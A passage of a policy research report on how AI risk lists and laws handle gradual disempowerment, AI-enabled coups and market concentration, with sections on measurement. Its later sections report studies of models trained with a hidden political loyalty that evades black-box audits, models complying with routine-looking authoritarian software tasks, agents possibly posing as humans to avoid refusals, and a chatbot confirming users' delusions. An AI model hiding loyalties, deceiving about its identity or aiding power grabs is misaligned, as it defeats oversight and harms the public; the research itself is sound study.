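If a video platform with 60 million European users planned to change its ranking software so that people saw more posts that start arguments, it would have to consider whether the change could damage public debate. This would apply even if none of the posts were false or illegal and nobody at the company intended harm. It would also apply however old the software was, because the duty depends on how many people use the service. The AI Act's test is narrower because it covers only risks specific to the most advanced models.

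Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the DSA does the better job of identifying systemic risk. They start from financial regulation, where the classic example is a run on one bank that brings down others. The danger there comes from how banks interact, so they see little reason to tie systemic risk to what one advanced AI model can do. They distinguish four ways AI could cause such failures:

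1. One widely used model fails everywhere at once.
2. Several models fail together.
3. AI within a large platform creates a feedback loop.
4. AI within governments, banks or police forces makes those institutions fragile.

The fourth is closest to gradual disempowerment, although its example, predictive policing that entrenches old biases, is more about unfair decisions than lost influence. The second would cover the combined effect of many models, which the EU Code's procedure can miss because it assesses models one at a time.

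The law leaves systemic risk undefined, and Hacker and colleagues note criticism that its open-ended list invites political pressure and lets platforms negotiate over what the law means. Regulators can supply some of the detail later, as the European Commission did for elections in its *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024).

Harm to civic discourse is at level 3 because every large platform has to assess it. Article 35 also requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they identify, but it sets no threshold that triggers a particular measure. Gradual disempowerment, AI-enabled coups and market concentration get no level. A platform might discuss fake videos that help a plotter win an election, but Article 34 does not require it to examine what happens when employers and ministries replace people with AI.

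### What the platforms reported

The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the Commission, summarised a year of assessments by 23 platforms and two search engines. Companies and civil society groups described risks to civic discourse from false voting dates, baseless claims of election fraud, harassment of candidates and officials, and foreign influence campaigns. One group, Democracy Reporting International, told the Board that several chatbots had given wrong or invented answers to basic questions about candidates and voting rules. The Board warned against treating civic discourse as a "catch-all category" for unpleasant debate, because lawful political speech needs protection.

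Most of these problems involve somebody misusing a platform. Liberties and EPD's *From first to second iteration* (2026), a review by two civil society organisations, found the same pattern across the assessments published in November 2025. The companies mainly blamed "bad actors" and treated their own ranking systems as neutral tools that such people might abuse. They also focused on election periods and said little about minority voices losing ground or people becoming afraid to speak. Companies tend to describe slow harms as misuse by outsiders, even where the law recognises that such harms can occur without a culprit.

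The reviewers graded each company from "very weak" to "very strong" on four questions, and "limited" is the middle grade.

| Question | Meta | Google | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company examine how its own design contributes to harm? | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| Does it take a broad view of civic discourse? | Weak | Limited | Weak |
| Can outsiders check whether its countermeasures work? | Very weak | Weak | Weak |
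| Does it explain who does the work and what outside advice changed? | Weak | Limited | Limited |

LinkedIn did consider whether its design could make harm worse, but largely concluded that its professional focus protected it. The worst grade is for evidence. Liberties and EPD suggest figures that companies could publish, such as how varied the political posts each user sees are, how strongly the ranking software amplifies them, and how often moderators make mistakes, but the companies gave none. At least some of the harm is therefore measurable, and the evidence is missing because of what platforms choose to collect or disclose.

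Their ratings are also hard to compare, so readers can't tell from them which service is safer. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) looked at how social media companies scored the severity of a risk in their earlier assessments. Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X five, while Google used no scale. Facebook rated child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before countermeasures and tier 2 after. Pinterest rated illegal content as a medium risk that its controls reduced to low.

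Watolla also criticises the Board for summarising the platforms' claims in its first report, in November 2025, without evaluating them. This is mostly fair, since the Board wrote that it was not judging compliance and repeated this in 2026. But Watolla is wrong that the Board covered only harms that had already happened, because the sentence quoted as proof means the opposite. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* reported that the Commission saw serious risks in that first round but considered the platforms' management of them generally effective. That favourable assessment is hard to reconcile with the Board's statement that it was not judging compliance.

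### What the auditors checked

Platforms must also pay an independent firm to audit them every year. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed the first nineteen audits and found that the auditors' opinions on risk assessment and mitigation were mostly positive. The auditors had mainly checked procedures, such as whether a company had documented its process and matched each risk with a countermeasure. At least three recommended clearer internal rules on when a new feature needs its own assessment. They did not say whether any existing feature should have had one, because they would have had to decide how large an impact counts as critical.

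Auditors gave no opinion on these duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission was already investigating these platforms, and an auditors' industry group had advised its members not to give opinions in such cases. Only X received negative opinions. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found gaps in how X had assessed its recommendation system, content moderation and advertising. X leaves more borderline posts online but limits how far they spread. It had presented this policy purely as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to consider whether the policy could also cause harm.

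X refused to carry out the recommendations, then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Albert concludes that the audits currently add very little on systemic risk.

Figures for the audits as a whole can give a different impression because they cover every duty in the Act. According to Compact (2026), 19 platforms received negative opinions in the second round. KPMG (2026), which audits some of the platforms, reports that only 6% of opinions were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. Both figures can be correct if failing one duty is enough for a negative overall opinion. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* is more positive about the audits than Albert is and describes them as more useful on average than the companies' own assessments.

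There is little sign yet that elections have become safer. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reports a "sobering picture" from votes held in Romania, Germany and Poland between November 2024 and May 2025. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules, but its investigation of X's systemic risk duties was still open at the time.

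The DSA has produced yearly public documents that researchers can criticise and regulators can follow up. But nobody has set a standard for how much damage to public debate is too much, so auditors have resorted to checking paperwork. A duty to assess gradual disempowerment would probably run into the same difficulty. An AI company also has little say over which jobs its customers automate, whereas a social network controls its own ranking software.

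### Britain's list of chronic risks

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, lists 26 chronic risks under seven themes. Chronic risks gradually erode the economy, communities, way of life or national security, whereas acute risks are events severe enough to need an emergency response and go in the National Risk Register. Chronic risks can also make acute risks more likely. Climate change, for example, makes severe storms more common. The government describes the analysis as its first risk assessment made specifically for the medium to long term.

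The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science decided that probabilities worked poorly for risks of this kind. They collected evidence and had experts inside and outside government challenge it. They then used scenarios and workshops to explore how each risk might develop, and mapped which risks could make others worse. A typical entry covers the current evidence, weak points and possible countermeasures, then the risk's short-term trajectory and longer-term uncertainties.

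The document also suggests an exercise for businesses and other organisations. A group picks several risks, perhaps at random, and writes a short scenario in which they combine. It traces the consequences over two to three years, then three to five, then five to twenty, and decides what the organisation should change. For example, a hospital trust could combine AI with skills shortages, and might find that automating junior work saves money for three years but then leaves too few experienced staff to notice when the software is wrong.

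This method suits gradual disempowerment well because it does not need a start date, a culprit or a number. The government even listed end-to-end encryption as a chronic risk while its analysis of that subject was still under review.

The analysis is more conventional on AI. Its AI entry covers biased outputs, fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation and job losses. According to the analysis, frontier AI could lead businesses to combine human and machine work more often than to automate jobs fully. Automating office work could also reduce income tax receipts, as fewer people would have jobs. Like the UN panel, the analysis treats this only as a budget problem, so gradual disempowerment gets no level.

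Market concentration has its own entry, "Dominance of global technology companies and concentration of risk". It describes high prices, customers who find it hard to switch supplier, and large collections of personal data that attract attackers. The UK Government also writes that a few dominant companies could threaten to relocate unless governments gave them low taxes and less regulation, "potentially weakening governmental control". Market concentration and this limited form of power concentration are both at level 2, because the UK Government invites organisations to choose from the list when they test their plans but does not require them to. AI-enabled coups get no level, because neither the AI entry nor the entry on technology companies describes anything like a coup.

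Because the analysis gives no probabilities, a minister cannot use it to decide whether AI deserves more money than antimicrobial resistance. Its countermeasures are only examples and may not reflect current policy. The Government Office for Science has since applied five scenarios to AI alone, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). They run to 2030 and range from slower progress than expected to rapid growth with widespread job losses.

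### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China released version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that this version discusses employment and other social effects, open-source models and catastrophic risks in more depth than the first did.

Passages quoted by China Daily (2025) include a warning that people may become emotionally dependent on humanlike AI products, which would then influence their behaviour, and a mention of AI vying with humanity for control. They also describe AI as restructuring traditional industries and "upending conventional views on employment, childbirth, and education", and so challenging the "traditional social order".

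A government has put these slow changes, which have no single culprit, in the same document as catastrophic risks. But the drafters worry about social order, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose their influence over the economy and the state. A government could try to protect social order by tightening its control, which would leave citizens with even less influence. These passages alone would not be enough to assign gradual disempowerment a level.

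The framework's aims also include sharing the benefits of AI with all of humanity, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Wider access would help poorer countries, but the same few firms could still supply everyone.

### Merger thresholds for market concentration

Competition authorities set numerical limits for market concentration using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market of four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% has an index of 3,000. If the two smallest merge, their combined 30% share contributes 900 points instead of 500, so the index rises by 400 to 3,400. The rise is always twice the product of the merging firms' shares, in this case 2 × 20 × 10.

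The US merger guidelines of 2023 presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The merger in the example would exceed both limits, so the two firms would have to rebut the presumption. The EU's merger guidelines of 2004 were more lenient. In a market with an index above 2,000, for instance, they treated a rise of less than 150 points as unlikely to cause concern except in special circumstances.

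Merger control is therefore close to level 4 for market concentration. It shows that a structural risk can have a threshold with legal consequences, although it is not an AI risk list. One weakness of the index is that its value depends on how an authority defines the market. For example, a firm with 80% of AI chip sales would have a much smaller share of all computer chips.

### AI partnerships, chips and cloud services

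Authorities have stopped at least one large deal in the AI supply chain. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block NVIDIA's purchase of Arm, whose chip designs many of NVIDIA's rivals use. The companies abandoned the deal two months later.

Regulators have found partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers harder to deal with, because the firms exchange money and computing power without one buying the other outright. The Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so EU merger rules did not apply. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached a similar result in March 2025, finding that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but that this influence had not become control. It added that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. The CMA had also decided that neither Amazon's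 nor Google's investment in Anthropic qualified for a full merger investigation.

In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships. They warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled staff, raise the cost of switching cloud provider, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. The study did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The UN panel took its market share figures for chips and cloud services from a 2025 paper on AI infrastructure by the OECD, which has no power to block mergers.

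Cloud services show the limits of merger law. According to the UK Government, two companies controlled 70–90% of the British cloud market in 2023. If they had equal shares, they would contribute between 2,450 (35² + 35²) and 4,050 (45² + 45²) points to the index, well above the American limit of 1,800. But authorities have no merger to block if the firms grew by building data centres and winning customers.

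### What competition law misses

Holding a dominant position is generally legal. EU law forbids dominant firms from abusing their position, for example by shutting out rivals unfairly, and US law prohibits a monopoly only if it also involves improper conduct. A company that comes to supply nearly all AI chips because its products are better breaks neither law.

Britain has partly closed this gap. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can impose rules on a firm with entrenched power in a digital market without first proving abuse. In July 2025, at the end of its cloud investigation, the CMA's inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider using this power on Amazon and Microsoft. Such rules could make it easier for customers to switch suppliers, which would gradually weaken a dominant firm.

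Competition law mostly doesn't cover political power, because competition authorities look at prices, quality, choice and innovation. An AI company with 20% of the market could reserve its strongest model for its chief executive, and the index would not change. The threat to relocate that the British government describes would not be a competition offence either, since a company that charged fair prices and treated its rivals properly could still make it if the country depended on its jobs or data centres.

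## Attempts to measure the risks

Competition authorities can compute market concentration from sales figures, but there is no accepted way to measure people's influence over society or the danger of a coup. A developer such as OpenAI, which tracks only risks it can test for, can leave out gradual disempowerment simply because it lacks such a measure. Since 2025, researchers have tried to develop measures by studying people's conversations with chatbots, testing how models respond to requests for power, and proposing statistics for whole economies.

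### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, from January 2026, covers 1.5 million conversations with the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote it with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used an automated tool that groups and summarises conversations so that researchers do not have to read them.

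The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates their view. Losing a skill does not count as disempowerment unless the person needs it to understand the world or act on their values, so the doctors described in the International AI Safety Report who became worse at finding tumours without AI would not automatically be disempowered.

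A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and any in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated distortion of reality, value judgements and actions in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Reality distortion was mild if Claude let a minor factual error pass and severe if it confirmed a delusion about a government plot. Distortion of value judgements was severe if the user systematically left moral questions to Claude, and distortion of actions was severe if the user handed over many decisions in different areas of life. The larger model also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence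 and personal vulnerability.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% |
| Severe potential for value judgement distortion | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential for action distortion | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe user vulnerability | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

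Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate and severe cases together make up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development, which accounts for around 40% of use. Some users ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed. Others sent messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it.

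To look for a trend, the team rated more than 500,000 older conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal subjects does not fully explain this, because rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or vulnerable people may have become more likely to leave feedback. As models made fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes would also have made up less of the sample. The paper does not attribute the rise to any particular model.

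Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, except when they showed signs of having acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. A company that trained its models on this feedback could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse.

The paper describes its limits. It covers one company's chatbot. Because it looks at each conversation separately, it cannot show what people did afterwards or how reliance builds up over months. Its figures for actual harm are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret its advice. The classifiers also make mistakes. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale, because a moderate case rated as severe would pass.

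### How far chatbots support human agency

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested models directly by giving every model the same invented questions. They define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their own future by acting in the world, and chose six chatbot behaviours that should support it.

| Behaviour | What the test looks for | Average score of 25 models |
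|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an unusual preference, such as a love of palindromes, even when it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Declining to decide for the user whether, say, to quit a job | 39.2% |
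| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 possible questions and rated their quality. The team kept 500 that were good and differed from one another. Another model, o3, started each answer at 10 points and deducted some for each fault. For example, an answer lost 7 points for giving a full solution to a student who had asked only for guidance.

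No company's models scored well on every measure. Anthropic's models were the most supportive overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models were not consistently better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current products.

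People disagree about what supports agency, and this affects the scores. The team asked 468 people to assess 900 of the answers and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The automated marker, o3, agreed with the average human score more closely (0.58) than individual people agreed with the average of the others (0.32). But an average of conflicting opinions isn't necessarily correct. An experienced user, for instance, might rather get an immediate answer than a clarifying question, and feel no less in control.

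The questions are all in English. Each allows only one reply, so the benchmark does not measure how a chatbot influences someone over weeks. Sturgeon and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic tool and discourage developers from trying to maximise their scores on it.

### Requests for help with taking power

Tests relevant to coups measure whether a model will help someone gain power over others. For *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 576 requests involving a change in power to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. In some requests the user gains power at nobody's expense, in some another person loses power without the user gaining any, and in some, called power grabs, the user takes power from someone else. Another 192 requests, such as one for a one-sided argument on a divisive issue, involve no change in power but tend to be refused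 for other reasons.

On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests for power grabs, which involve both. The last figure is higher than the sum of the first two, 17.6%, so something about a power grab beyond the gain and the loss seems to raise the refusal rate. The models refused 13.8% of power grabs against an individual and 41.3% of those against a whole society. They also refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which could give such agents a reason to pose as people.

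A low refusal rate is not necessarily a fault, because none of the requests involves illegal or harmful means and many ambitions of this kind are ordinary, such as wanting a promotion that would displace one's manager. A high rate may reflect general caution, since the models refused 20.3% of the requests that involved no change in power, and those that refused often in one category tended to do so in the others. Martorell and colleagues also tested only first replies, with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off. They state that they measured bias in refusals, not any effect on who holds power.

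Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* used requests that were much more clearly wrong, such as building a mass surveillance system or finding a company's critics through their user data. In March 2026, Hall tested five models on 138 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with about half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When the request was a routine change to software whose code openly showed an authoritarian purpose, all five complied almost every time. AI models scored the responses, and Hall had not yet checked the scores against human ratings or submitted the work for peer review.

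The result with software supports the worry that an official could get help with a coup by presenting each step as ordinary office work. But Hall also considers the objection that models which refuse anything open to misuse would be useless to legitimate governments, and that elected officials, not private companies, should decide such matters. He thinks models should at least be able to recognise what kind of system they are helping to build.

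Other tests measure models' attitudes. *AuAu* (2026) applies a psychological measure of authoritarianism, which covers aggression approved by authority, submission to authority and attachment to traditional norms. All 17 models showed substantial authoritarian tendencies, regardless of their country of origin. Authoritarian instructions from the operator made these tendencies much stronger in all but two models. However, a model's questionnaire answers may not match what it does when someone asks for help, and a model with no authoritarian views could still carry out routine tasks for someone plotting a coup.

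### Looking for a secret loyalty

A plotter who had made a model secretly loyal to them would not need to persuade it to help. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could detect such a loyalty. They trained small open models of three sizes to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations designed to trigger it, and almost never when the conversation concerned a different politician.

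The audits were "black-box", meaning the auditors could only send messages to the model and read its replies. Five standard techniques detected nothing in any model unless the auditors knew which politician it served. Even with that knowledge, no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time. An automated auditing agent could not reliably tell loyal models from untrained ones unless it also knew what triggered the loyalty. Checking the training data worked better. In the hardest case, a monitor gave its highest suspicion rating to three of the 100 samples it read, and one of the three was a planted example.

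Lamerton and Roger used small samples and did not try methods that examine a model's internal workings, which might work better. A determined attacker might also disguise the training data. Even so, their results support the EU Code's requirement that companies check training data for tampering. They also show that a clean audit proves little, because a model with a well-hidden loyalty can get the same result as a model with none.

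### Statistics for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for entire economies, cultures and states. Economic indicators include the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, researchers could track how many people have close relationships with AI and how deep these are. For politics, one suggestion is to measure the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. This measure would be difficult to interpret, since tax codes were hard to understand long before AI.

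The traditional economic measure is labour's share of GDP, which Kulveit and colleagues would supplement with AI's share. Labour's share can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, such as higher profits in a concentrated market. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines a narrower measure, the part of all labour income that goes to people:

human share = (human wage × human labour) ÷ (human wage × human labour + AI wage × AI labour)

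Suppose a country has 10 million workers who earn an average of $50,000 a year, or $500 billion in total. AI systems receive no wages, so a statistician has to choose a substitute, and the choice changes the result. One option is what companies pay for AI services. If they pay $20 billion, the human share is 500 ÷ 520, or about 96%. Another option is what the same work would have cost if people had done it. If AI does the work of 4 million people, that comes to $200 billion, and the human share is 500 ÷ 700, or about 71%.

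Price changes also distort the first method. If competition halved the price of AI services and companies used the same amount, the human share would rise to 98%, even though people would have become easier to replace. The second method avoids this problem but requires estimating how many people each AI system replaces, including for work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

Other changes could distort the figure under either method. If 2 million people retired and AI use stayed the same, the second method would still show a fall from 71% to 67%. If a small group of engineers earned very high salaries, the human share could stay high while most people's wages collapsed. Companies may also run AI on their own computers or buy it as part of other software, which leaves no separate price to record.

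*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* calls the ratio "human economic power", but a group's income is not always a good guide to its power. In many past societies, the people who did nearly all the work had almost no say in how they were governed. Pensioners today earn no wages, but politicians listen closely to them because they vote.

The share of a government's revenue that comes from taxes on work would be a measure closer to politics. The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) takes up Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with oil states and calls for a tax on AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. But such a tax would itself lower this share and make the indicator look worse. A government could also lower the share by cutting income tax and raising sales tax, with no AI involved. Norway earns a great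 deal from oil and remains a strong democracy, so the link between a government's revenue and its responsiveness to citizens depends on the country's institutions too.

Counting the decisions that AI makes doesn't show whether people have lost control over them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals and rules. A useful measure would have to include whether people can still challenge and reverse what the systems decide. A ministry could test this by checking how often its staff overturn an AI recommendation, and whether they could run the office for a month without the system. Both results would need careful interpretation. For example, staff might rarely overturn recommendations because the recommendations are good.

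### From one conversation or model to a society

None of the tests of conversations and models shows whether a society is losing influence. The study of Claude conversations covers only the consumer product, so it would miss a bank that replaced all its loan officers with accurate, honest software. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

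The paper does propose a connection. Before AI systems compete with people directly, people working with AI will probably compete with people working without it. If the teams that use AI win contracts and audiences, but their output drifts from what their human members value, more and more of the economy and culture will drift too. To test this, researchers would have to compare the decisions of teams with and without AI over several years and in many industries. Such a comparison would also begin to address the UN panel's complaint that current evidence misses cumulative effects.

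Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, studies that follow users across many conversations, and randomised trials. These would improve the evidence about individuals, but researchers cannot randomly assign governments to automate their ministries. The next best approach is to compare places that adopt AI at different speeds. However, countries that automate faster may also be richer or have greater labour shortages, and those differences could affect people's influence too.

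The risk of AI-enabled coups is hard to measure partly because testers lack access to companies' internal models. Hall notes that tests of a public model cannot show what the head of an AI company could do with the power to change it. Running the same tests on internal models would help, but a coup's success would still depend on soldiers, courts and crowds, which no test of a model includes.

### From a number to a limit

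Even an accurate measurement would not settle where to set a limit. A limit on help with biological weapons is easier to justify because the harm from an attack is obvious. No society has yet lost its influence to AI, so no past case shows whether people lose their political voice when their share of labour income falls to 70%, 40% or 10%. That share could also fall for a welcome reason, such as people choosing to retire early on the proceeds of AI.

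Choosing a limit also means deciding what people should want. Users often liked the conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as potentially disempowering, and a company that blocked those conversations would be overruling its customers for their own good. Nobody has established a correct refusal rate for PowerBench. A target of 100% would deny people help with an ordinary job application, while a target of zero would allow every request.

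A limit can also distort the measurement. If a developer had to reach a certain score on HumanAgencyBench, it could train its model to always ask a clarifying question, which would raise the score but annoy users. A mandatory loyalty audit would be easy to pass if the audit rarely found anything. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) converts benchmark results, including tests of authoritarian values, into letter grades for nine developers under the EU Code. Anthropic gets a B+ and Mistral an F+. The grades make developers easier to compare, but the Code doesn't require a developer to do anything because of its grade.

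Regulators accept crude limits elsewhere. The EU, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, which does not measure harm but works because crossing it leads to an assessment rather than an automatic ban. A company could similarly promise to investigate and publish an explanation whenever the rate of severe disempowerment cases doubled from one model to the next. This would require a consistent method of measurement and a baseline, but not agreement on how much disempowerment a society can tolerate.

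Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions and rating scales, so other developers could start measuring now. But the baseline is still missing, even for Claude, because the December 2025 rates cover a single week and the trend comes from a different set of conversations, in which users chose to leave feedback.

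## Why these risks rarely become list entries

Poor measurement cannot be the only reason these risks are left off lists. Economists have measured market concentration for decades, yet OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have no category for it in their frameworks. Microsoft also lists two dangers for which it has not yet set thresholds. Five other explanations are plausible: the risks have no culprit, the rules deal with one model at a time, other authorities are already responsible, there is little evidence, and those who write the lists may be possible culprits themselves. Each explanation fits only some of the lists. The omission of AI-enabled coups is the hardest to explain, because coups have culprits and testers could check some of what a plotter would need.

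### Research lists and governance documents

Researchers mention these risks fairly often. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) compiles the entries from existing lists of AI risks. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 entries from 74 documents. The team found 43 of these documents by searching databases and reference lists, which produced 17,288 articles, 91 of which they read in full. Experts suggested the other 31 by December 2025. A single reviewer sorted each entry into one of 24 subdomains.

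| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 4% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | 3% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | Under 1% |

The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a typical subdomain appears in about a third of documents. Power centralisation ranks eighth, and loss of human agency is about average.

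Both subdomains are broader than the risks in the 2025 research reports. The one on power includes monopolies and totalitarian government, but also paywalls and poor service for speakers of less common languages. The one on agency includes both people letting a chatbot choose what they eat and companies handing over control to stay competitive. Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way. They also excluded documents about a single category of risk, which would probably rule out both *Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI-Enabled Coups*.

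Official documents in the repository differ in whether they cover power centralisation and loss of agency. Slattery and colleagues found power centralisation but not loss of agency in the 2024 and 2025 editions of the International AI Safety Report. They found loss of agency but not power centralisation in a 2023 document from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and a 2024 one from TC260, a Chinese standards committee. Britain's Government Office for Science covered both in 2023, and NIST, the US standards institute, covered neither in 2024. Another reader might have coded the 2025 International AI Safety Report as covering loss of agency, since its idea of passive loss of control is close to gradual disempowerment.

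Power gets much less attention in laws and policies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate about 1,000 governance documents against the same 24 subdomains. Power centralisation was among the five subdomains covered by the fewest documents, along with AI welfare, multi-agent risks, environmental harm, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. The best-covered subdomains included security, privacy and transparency. Loss of human agency was in neither the top five nor the bottom five. The Initiative's written findings rank the subdomains without giving percentages, so they do not show how large the differences are.

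The documents come from AGORA, an archive kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For the pilot, researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to find coverage where a text merely uses the language of governance. The Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses the archive as it stood on 23 March 2026, reports that a systematic check of the ratings is still under way. Most of the documents are American, and many are federal proposals, so the low rank of power centralisation is a reasonable description of American AI policy but weaker evidence about other countries.

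Experts seem to take the subject seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 of them rated the 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They placed power centralisation among the five most severe harms likely in the next five years. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from it above 10%, even with practical countermeasures. These are opinions about a broad subdomain, and nobody can yet check them, but they make it unlikely that governments neglect the subject because specialists have dismissed it.

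### No culprit

Analysts used to sort the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody intends harm, and accidents, where a system fails. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued that this leaves out structure, meaning the incentives and relationships that a technology changes. The summary published by GovAI mentions AI's possible effects on nuclear deterrence, which could make war more likely even if nobody intends harm and no system fails.

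The word "structural" also affects how people assign blame. In a comment under *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes even though they call them accidents. To him, "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. This is a problem for regulators, who need a specific party to instruct and, if necessary, fine.

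When a harm results from many separate decisions, it is hard to hold anyone responsible, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. If 300 companies each replace a tenth of their staff with AI, every decision may be lawful and sensible, and no single company will have caused the fall in workers' bargaining power. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell built their 2023 taxonomy of AI risks around this problem, classifying harms by whose actions led to them, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately. Slattery and colleagues cite Critch and Russell's comparison with the fossil fuel industry, where companies pursue profit while their pollution harms others.

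Gradual disempowerment has no clear culprit, which helps explain why the laws of California, New York and Illinois omit it. An attorney general has to enforce those laws against a particular developer. But many listed risks have no culprit either. In the repository, 35% of the entries describe unintentional harm and another 30% leave the intention unclear. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to assess harm to public debate whether or not anyone meant to cause it.

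This explanation fails for coups. Slattery and colleagues also classified the entries by cause, and the most common combination, at 18%, was a human who intentionally causes harm after a model's deployment. A president who seizes power with robot soldiers fits that description. But a company head who builds a secret loyalty into a model acts before deployment, and only 2% of entries describe intentional harm by humans at that stage. People who write risk lists may therefore not be used to thinking of developers as attackers.

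A risk can also have both culprits and structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post, notes that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. A coup plotter may need hurried military purchasing and weak courts as much as a loyal AI model. Someone who files coups under "misuse" may therefore overlook the purchasing, or overlook the plotter if they file them under "structure".

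### No threshold in the model

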